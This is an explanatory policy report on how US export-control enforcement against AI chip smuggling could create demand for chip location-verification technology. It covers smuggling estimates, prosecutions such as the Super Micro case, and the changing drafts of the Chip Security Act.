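# US export-control enforcement as a source of demand for AI chip verification technology

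## Why might chip verification need a buyer before there is a treaty?

Advanced AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs), do very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running a modern AI model. The best known are the American company Nvidia's H100 and H200, its newer Blackwell generation, and the Vera Rubin chips it now sells. Its American rival AMD offers comparable chips such as the MI325X. Data centres link thousands of these chips together. AI developers need them and only a few companies can make them, so governments that want some control over AI have tended to start with the chips.

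US export controls require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, its head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that the bureau's mission is to safeguard critical American technology and supply chains. BIS placed a general set of controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

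### What the rules forbid

The controls work through licensing rather than a flat ban. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), by late November 2026 a seller needed a licence to ship advanced GPUs to any buyer in about 45 countries, or to ship them anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country on a US list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS presumes it will deny licences for the strongest chips bound for China. Since 15 January 2026, when it issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has decided case by case on a weaker class of chips, those with a "total processing performance" (a measure of peak computing power) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls within both limits.

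In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to remote access, which physical shipment rules miss because a Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia without importing a chip. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that gives such companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, roughly the power of 750 H100s or H200s according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already in place, because an operator must get permission before it starts selling this kind of access. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need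 a licence, because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Diversion happens when a legally exported chip reaches a place or user that the rules forbid, and smuggling is deliberate diversion.

Many chips pass from a server builder such as Dell or Super Micro to a distributor and then a reseller before reaching a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that neither Nvidia nor the server builder is liable for what a reseller does afterwards, unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. (BIS does not excuse deliberate ignorance.) The foreign reseller is liable, but BIS may struggle to obtain its records. The company that could most easily build a tracking feature into the chip therefore carries little of the legal risk if the chip is diverted, and has little reason to build one unprompted.

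BIS enforces these controls with a small staff. GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in fiscal 2013. In 2024 the bureau handled over 45,000 licence applications, worth more than $500 billion, and made about 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries, according to the text of a House bill, H.R. 4505, on Congress.wiki. An end-use check is either an inquiry into the buyer before BIS grants a licence or a verification after the goods arrive, according to an audit of checks on shipments to Russia and Belarus by the department's inspector general (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). In a second audit, the inspector general found that verifications after shipment covered less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). These figures cover goods of every kind, so they do not show how often BIS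 checks AI chips.

### Two meanings of verification

Avellar and Grunewald define verification in export enforcement as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has broken the controls. Location checks establish whether the chips are still where the licence says, and range from visits by inspectors to software that times a chip's replies to a distant server. End-user checks look into who is buying, for instance by tracing who owns a shell company. End-use checks look into what the computing power is for. A company that sells chips directly can compare the buyer's declared use with its actual line of business before the sale. In July 2026, the date of the law Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access, so checks on rented computing power were mostly a matter for the future. Americans could already need a licence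 to help train an AI model if they knew that the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country such as China. Four months later, the remote-access rule gave chip suppliers a reason to ask a data centre who its customers are, and BIS treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is keeping the agreed rules, usually by detecting violations. The parties are states, and the paper assumes that the violators are also states, with plenty of money and skill. Such a state might extract the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity, then fake the chip's location. Export enforcers also face state-backed opponents, but they spend much of their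 effort on brokers and front companies, against whom a check is worth having even if it only makes evasion more expensive.

A treaty inspector would begin with much the same question as an export officer, namely where the AI chips are. Scher and Thiergart consider three things a treaty might need to establish: where the chips are, whether known chips are being put to a forbidden use such as a very large training run, and whether tests of an AI model are genuine. Their method for checking training runs also begins by locating the chips. They prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

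### Tools that take years, and a customer who does not exist yet

Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research and development before anyone can use them. One proposal is to place a secure processor beside each AI chip to record or limit what the chip does, in an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. Adding such devices to existing chips or servers would probably take one to three years. Building stronger security into new chips would take two to five, including the time for those chips to make up most of the world's stock. A data centre that rival governments both trust, where inspectors could re-run samples of each side's declared work, might also need years of collaboration, because neither side can assume that the hardware has no back door.

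Chips that have already left the factory lack these features, so inspectors would have to find them through records and visits, and each unrecorded resale makes that harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. A stock of untracked chips that seems too small to worry about today could therefore become a concern later.

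Given these lead times, governments' incentives create a deadlock. A state has little reason to pay for a treaty-checking tool while there is no treaty to check, but negotiators may refuse to sign an agreement if they cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it. Scher and Thiergart argue that agreements about such a high-stakes technology must be backed by verification, and that effective verification has helped bring about agreements in the past. If they are right, the lack of verification tools is one reason there is no treaty.

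Scher and Thiergart also think that many AI agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, provided that governments really want verification and let inspectors in. Inspectors who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras can do some of the work that a chip feature would otherwise do. But few governments will want a rival's inspectors inside the buildings where they train their most advanced AI. Remote checks would require less access, since a chip could in principle show roughly where it is without a site visit. The case for early tools is therefore mainly that they would make an agreement less intrusive, and so easier to sign.

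The proposed solution is to find a customer whose need does not depend on a treaty, and US export enforcement is the obvious candidate. Avellar and Grunewald write that building verification for export controls offers "an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements", while strengthening enforcement immediately. Scher and Thiergart, whose focus was a treaty, had earlier made a similar argument. They urged governments to "begin closely tracking AI chips, both domestically and internationally, where possible", and suggested following the resale of H100s throughout 2025. They argued that early work could be crucial even if no international agreement follows, because many of the same tools would serve domestic regulation.

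Avellar and Grunewald are talking about testing, and Scher and Thiergart about what governments ought to do. Neither statement quite claims that domestic enforcement will pay for treaty tools. That claim also assumes that the US government, or the companies it regulates, will buy technology instead of simply hiring more inspectors, and that what they buy will resemble what a treaty needs. There is some reason to doubt the second assumption. Avellar and Grunewald picked their ten mechanisms because someone could put each in place within about a year, using existing law, technology or institutions. The work that Scher and Thiergart most want governments to start early is inherently slow: tamper-proof processors, trusted data centres, and chips that can run AI models but are useless for training them. An enforcement agency trying to catch smugglers this year has no obvious use for most of that.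 The two papers do overlap on tracking chips, which is why the argument relies so heavily on location checks.

Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if strong export controls and very good security around its AI models preserved its lead. They also observe that the controls keep AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments would need to join an agreement. Export controls could therefore replace a treaty at one time and make one easier to reach at another.

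### Four kinds of demand

"Demand" for verification can mean a legal duty, a government purchase, a commercial purchase or a research grant, and the money goes to different recipients in each case.

The United States already requires some AI chip exporters to pay for verification. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter that wants case-by-case review of a sale to China must have an independent American laboratory confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the country. The laboratories check the chips' performance, not their location. The rule may not bring them many customers, since BIS expected about 100 additional licence applications a year. Eastland also reported, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026, that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make the Commerce Department require a means of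 detecting diversion for exported advanced chips, would create a much broader duty. It was not yet law on 4 December, but Eastland's unnamed sources said that the lawmakers whose consent it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill.

A government purchase is simpler, because an agency spends its own budget. BIS has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, and Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* lists 1,077 new full-time positions in the request. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 additional enforcement agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million. This money would fund verification in the broad sense, because agents carry out checks, but very little of the spending these accounts describe is for new technology. Avellar and Grunewald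 doubt that even the full sum would close the bureau's resource gap, so they favour methods in which private companies do much of the work.

Companies may also acquire verification tools for business reasons, such as reassuring a supplier or protecting a reputation. The closest example is Nvidia's announcement on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track where processors are for US government audits. Nvidia acted before Congress had passed the bill, so in a narrow sense this is commercial demand. But senators questioned its chief executive about export compliance three days later, and the neoclouds have to accept the software to remain customers.

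Research grants can pay for a study or a prototype before anyone has to use the result, but they cannot oblige a data centre to install the technology. Bruna Avellar, for instance, did part of the work on verification methods during a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which first published the report. Grants seem the natural source of money for the slow items on Scher and Thiergart's list, which no export rule yet requires.

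### Four tests

Whether export enforcement can create enough demand for chip verification without a treaty depends on four questions, each of which needs its own answer.

1. Is there a duty or a purchaser? A bill that Congress has not passed is neither, and nor is a recommendation by researchers. The laboratory testing rule of January 2026 meets this test. Avellar and Grunewald's idea of ordering buyers to send back randomly chosen chips within a day or two does not, because no enforcer uses it yet.

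2. Does money reach the people who build tools? A company can often meet a duty with paperwork, with auditors, or with engineers already on its payroll. If Nvidia writes the software itself and gives it away with the chips, an independent developer of verification technology may earn nothing from a law that looks, on paper, like a large new market.

3. Do the tools fit a treaty? A system that an American company runs for an American agency may satisfy BIS completely and still be worthless to a Chinese negotiator, who would have to trust it, and to an American one, who would need it to withstand a determined government. Trust is already short: Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the US proposals to track chips appear to have fed Chinese authorities' doubts about the security of Nvidia's processors.

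4. Would somebody have built them anyway? Modern AI chips already carry the secret keys that let them prove their identity, and Nvidia has said, as Transformer also reports, that its GPUs can gather the data a location check needs. Data centre operators might want software that keeps track of their processors even if no chip had ever been smuggled. On the other hand, Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds in the same week that the last lawmaker cleared the way for the Chip Security Act. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of the product the company owes to its customers and how much to Congress.

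## How much smuggling is there, and why does it lead to calls for technology?

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. The published figures are extrapolations from known cases, and researchers have raised them sharply. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that the number for that year was in the hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS 2023).

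*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the estimate by running a simulation many times, each time drawing random values for things they could not observe, such as how many front companies smugglers run and how much each one orders. They modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers abroad and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chipmakers, and send some of the chips to China. If the median is right, smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but the model gives a range of 1 to 40 percent.

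The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call this data patchy and likely unreliable, which seems fair, since sellers can advertise chips they do not have and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

A newer estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing power, runs to the end of 2025. Like ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, it counts chips in "H100-equivalents", meaning a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. By this measure, 400 of Nvidia's older A100s count as 126. Smugglers moved on to the much faster Blackwell chips in 2025, so a plain count of chips would understate the growth in smuggled computing power.

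| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | hundreds of chips | up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

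Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power under Epoch AI's central estimate, and most of it at the top of the estimate's range.

### Why the range is so wide

Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling in two ways and blended the results. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Epoch AI then discounts for false or exaggerated allegations and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of smuggled-chip dealers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

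The first method depends on the share of smuggling that investigators find. If they find 10 percent, 100 known smuggled chips imply a total of 1,000, but if they find 80 percent, the total is only 125. Epoch AI's median estimate of this share is about 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those are reasonable analogies, but no evidence from the chip trade establishes the actual share.

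Two of the known cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list (about 252,000 of 282,000). US authorities have announced no charges in the Megaspeed case, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of that company's missing chips went to China.

Two of the three larger estimates rely on the third, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk's analyst built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's dealer-based method borrows the CNAS assumptions about how many dealers there are and how much they sell. If CNAS was badly wrong about the Chinese dealers, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

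Customs data provides a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to lie to Malaysian customs but less reason to lie to Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips, so Epoch AI claims only that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

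The amount of smuggling documented in individual shipments is far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found 50 diverted shipments of Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it could count only chips named in the records.

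### One route, and where liability stops

A typical smuggled chip changes hands several times, and most of the sales along the way are legal.

1. Nvidia sells the chip to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which installs it in a server with several others.
2. The server builder sells the server to a distributor. There are only a few large ones, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.
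3. The distributor sells to a reseller. Resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald.
4. The reseller sells to a company in, say, Malaysia that claims to run a data centre. Until November 2026 this sale generally needed no US licence, provided the company did not have a parent in China or another restricted country.
5. The company is a shell. It relabels the boxes, sometimes as tea or toys, and ships them to China. Grunewald told Transformer that such companies then simply disappear.
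6. A broker in China sells the server to the final user.

Smugglers can skip steps by using a front company with enough money to buy directly from the server builder, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

The first clear breach of US law comes at step 5. Companies earlier in the chain are liable only if they knew of the plan, though they must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs. The shell company is liable wherever it is, because US export law applies to the goods even after they leave the country. BIS can fine it without another government's help, but arresting its owners is harder because the Justice Department has to indict them and another country has to hand them over. Liability legally extends to the final buyer, but it becomes harder to enforce at the reseller, and by step 6 the chip is in China, where nobody will enforce the rule.

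### What prosecutors allege and what they have proved

The largest case became public in March 2026. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of a large American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment doesn't name the server maker, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. The server maker shipped them to Taiwan and on to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The most specific allegation about how many reached China is that at least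 $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

The alleged deception of auditors and inspectors has influenced the debate about technology more than any other part of the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers and showed them to the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers and putting them on the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

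Sun admitted his own part on 8 October 2026, when he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea does not settle the case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026) and was still denying the charges in October (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). It also does not prove that the whole $2.5 billion went to China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of it did. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself, and Chang was a fugitive when they announced the case.

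Prosecutors brought a much smaller case in November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch AI lists it as the Janford Realtor case, with 400 A100s, and the government is seeking the forfeiture of 50 H200s. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged* describes separate charges against three men who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand. Federal authorities have since arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, who has been accused, but not convicted, of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

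Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, is under investigation but has not so far been charged. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so are unaccounted for, but that does not establish that they are in China.

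The US government gave its account of the Megaspeed investigation in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published in mid-November. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the timeline. The Commerce Department opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Singapore's police found no offence but barred Huang from returning, and their inquiries continue. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

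By the time of that statement, the US government had charged a total of 17 people in six chip-smuggling cases. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers there. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted an Nvidia manager, whom they describe as the "core figure" in a network that allegedly smuggled 74 servers to China and tried to smuggle 56 more. Nvidia says it found no sign that he knew, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

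### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

A participant in the Super Micro scheme has pleaded guilty, and a plea deal in another case on Epoch AI's list, involving a company called Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that the Super Micro plea has made untenable. It was already hard to defend when he made it, because reporters had described individual deals worth more than $100 million in 2024 and the Commerce Department had been looking into one of Nvidia's largest Southeast Asian customers since that year.

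On 1 December 2026, Huang made a narrower claim, telling lawmakers that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. This could be true even if every smuggling estimate is right, since a company can sell to a smuggler without believing that he is one. It is also the claim that matters legally, because liability after resale depends on knowledge. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors regard the company as a witness, not a target.

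### From fake servers to chips that answer for themselves

The argument for technology starts from the ways smugglers beat older checks. Buyers forged end-user documents, and inspectors looked at stickers that someone had moved. Smugglers had used this trick before the Super Micro case. *Written Testimony*, which Allen gave to a House committee, cites a December 2024 investigation that found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. Anyone can print a serial number, but the secret key inside a modern AI chip is very hard to extract. A replica in a warehouse would therefore fail a check that requires a response from the chip itself.

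There is also the matter of what BIS can see. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the bureau had no reliable way of knowing where chips go after the first export. A bureau with few agents would gain a lot from a list of chips that had stopped reporting from where they should be. CNAS made software-based location checks one of its six recommendations in 2025, and suggested that BIS require owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. (Grunewald worked on both the CNAS estimate and the later paper on verification methods, so the people measuring the problem and the people proposing this solution overlap.)

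Simpler measures can also catch or prevent smuggling, and may be worth trying before new technology. The dummy servers did not work, so an inspector could have exposed the fraud by plugging one in, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap of 50,000 chips without any new technology. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital waybills, none of which require changes to the chip. The better argument for location checks is scale, since an inspector can plug in a sample of servers during a visit but cannot do so every week in every data centre in Southeast Asia.

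### Which schemes would a location check have caught?

The most commonly proposed check times a chip's reply to a server, because a chip that replies quickly enough to a server in Malaysia cannot be in Beijing.

A check would probably have exposed the Super Micro scheme, though not at once. Company-1 claimed to be storing its servers, and stored servers are switched off, so their failure to respond would at first have had an innocent explanation. Avellar and Grunewald note that these checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing. The rule would need a deadline after which a failure to respond counts against the buyer. The check would not have recovered servers that had already gone, and about $510 million worth allegedly went in a few weeks. But the orders ran over two years, and a failed check on the early ones could have stopped the later ones.

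The same reasoning applies to Thailand and Malaysia, but less certainly, because the demonstrations that Transformer describes used H100s and most of the chips in the November 2025 case were older A100s.

In the Megaspeed case, a location check would help to answer the main open question of whether the missing chips are in China, in another data centre or in boxes. Senator Maria Cantwell raised a second concern in November 2026, when she cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A location check would not address this concern, because chips used this way are where they are supposed to be.

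The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 carrying data on hard drives, built AI models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025). Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, checking their location would not have detected this activity.

A check could flag chips that reach small dealers and universities if it still applied after several resales. But a buyer of a few dozen chips can keep them offline, and there may be nobody left to hold responsible for them. The same is true of most chips already in China. Location checks would need a firmware update from Nvidia, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it.

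Location checks look mixed when judged by the number of smuggling schemes but much better when judged by volume. Super Micro and Megaspeed dominate the known cases, and both involve a large buyer who claimed to hold its servers in Southeast Asia. Such a buyer is identifiable, depends on its supplier and has more orders to place, so it would have something to lose by failing a check. The estimates make location checks look more useful than they are in one respect, because Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China and leaves out Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, which was generally legal at the time. If smuggling becomes harder, some of the demand will presumably move to rented chips, where only a check on customers or on use would find it.

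Prosecutors say that insiders at the server maker helped to deceive its compliance team, and prosecutors in Taiwan have accused an Nvidia employee. If the results of a location check went only to the seller, such insiders could explain away a failure, so a regulator would have reason to want the results sent directly to BIS.

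## What would the Chip Security Act require?

Whether BIS ever receives location results directly from chips depends on whether Congress passes the Chip Security Act, and in which version. Its supporters mostly describe it as a tracking bill. FDD Action, a Washington lobbying group, told members of Congress in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill would make chip manufacturers adopt technical measures against smuggling. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, praised it for "implementing location verification" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga. The tracking description is fair for the May 2025 text, but later versions are looser and might let an exporter comply by sending someone to count servers.

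### The first version

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan and seven co-sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which is almost identical but gives the Defense Secretary no role.

The main clause gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every covered chip. The duty would apply whenever someone exported a chip, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within a foreign country. It would therefore still apply when a chip was resold, but it would not apply to a chip already in a foreign data centre until someone moved it or passed it on.

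The bill defined a mechanism broadly, as software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or a physical safeguard, but its main clause required the mechanism to verify location. Exporters also had to "outfit" the chip with the mechanism, so an inspector's visit would not qualify.

The bill identified the chips it covered by their numbers on the US export control list, mainly 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It also covered certain entries ending in ".z", which are for equally powerful goods that belong to another category. It made no exception for chips sold to gamers.

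Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. The weakness of this requirement is that exporters who don't look for such information will rarely obtain it.

As a second stage, the bill required Commerce to study within a year what stronger mechanisms to add. The study had to examine "workload verification methods" (ways to check what a chip is computing) and ways to change how a chip works once smugglers have it. If the Secretary found any mechanism appropriate, he had to require it within two years of finishing the study, and the bill contained no waiver.

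This version was the best one for companies that build verification tools, because every exporter would have needed a location check within six months, and a compulsory order for something stronger might have followed. The location check, which was the first stage, covered only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so a tool still in the laboratory that day would not count. The later texts keep that condition in nearly the same words. The first stage would benefit companies that already have a working product, and any demand for new research would have to come from the second stage.

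### Audits join the list

In July 2025 a draft substitute, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), replaced the one-line definition of a mechanism with a menu:

1. periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
2. periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, provided the company keeps continuous and secure control of them;
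3. "ping-based" location verification, in which a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) times a chip's reply to a signal;
4. other mechanisms that Commerce decides can verify location with significant confidence.

The draft also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which allows for human inspectors, and moved the 180-day deadlines to one year. A cleaner draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), followed on 29 August 2025. Huizenga prepared it for that year's defence bill. It required only that a mechanism "permit" location verification. This covered audits, because a person counting servers in a building in Johor verifies where they are.

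The August draft dropped workload verification and the disabling of smuggled chips from the list of topics Commerce had to study, but still let Commerce examine any other method it thought appropriate. The draft added that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or hardware-based location verification. It also required Commerce to develop incentives, such as faster licensing, for adopting stronger mechanisms, but kept the rule that Commerce "shall" require any improvement it identified.

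Parts of this draft were unfinished. For example, it gave Commerce two years to complete its study but only one year to report the results to Congress.

### The version the committee passed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026), who describes herself as a concerned reader with no legal background, quotes and criticises the revised bill's main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Her account of what changed since May 2025 matches the original bills.

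The committee kept the one-year deadline but removed location verification from the main duty. A mechanism now had to enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip had illegally gone to a "destination of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". Audits could still qualify. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, lists the possible mechanisms as "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers" in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

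The change from asking where a chip is to asking whether it is in China suits a ping check, which can rule places out but cannot give an exact address. But if a Malaysian buyer quietly moved its servers to an unapproved data centre in Thailand, they could still pass the check as long as Thailand was not a destination of concern. The May 2025 bill would have required an exporter who learned of the move to report it. Diversion to China often begins with an unexplained move to a third country.

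The committee also weakened the second stage. Commerce "may" now require stronger mechanisms, rather than "shall" as in the 2025 version, and the study that precedes them is due after two years instead of one.

The committee's wording strengthened the reporting duty, though it was less detailed in one respect and gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days to write the rule. The rule had to require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. A chip's failure to respond would therefore eventually trigger a report, whereas under the 2025 wording it did not count as credible information. In the Super Micro case, the company that was supposedly storing the servers would have had to explain why none of them responded. This change gets less attention than the weakened clauses, but for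 catching smugglers it may be worth as much as the six months lost to the later deadline.

### The June 2026 amendment

Huizenga offered a further version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), on 28 June 2026 as an addition to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Under this version, Commerce would start assessing possible mechanisms on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 days and finish it within a year. That leaves about two months between the report and the draft rule, and about three more for public comment and revision.

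The main duty would then apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report. Those recommendations must be feasible and cost-effective, detect diversion effectively and preserve American technological leadership. Commerce would therefore set the limits of what it had to require. If it recommended ping checks for every chip, exporters would need them, but if it recommended only audits, the statute would create no demand for other verification methods.

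Commerce could also set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a written attestation from an established American cloud company but require ping checks from a new reseller in Southeast Asia.

The committee's final rule "includes" a duty to report failed checks, but the later June rule "may include" one, so Commerce could leave it out. If it did, a seller could learn that a thousand chips had stopped responding and have no specific duty under the Act to tell anyone.

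| | May 2025 bills | August 2025 draft | Committee text, March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What exporters' mechanisms must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification | Show whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's report recommends |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
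| Audits on the list | No list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting to BIS | Must report credible information | Must report credible information | Rule must cover failed checks | Rule may cover failed checks |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Action after the study | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it identifies | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

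The June amendment covers fewer products. It applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes central processors and most network-switch chips. It places no duties on factories that make chips to somebody else's design, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

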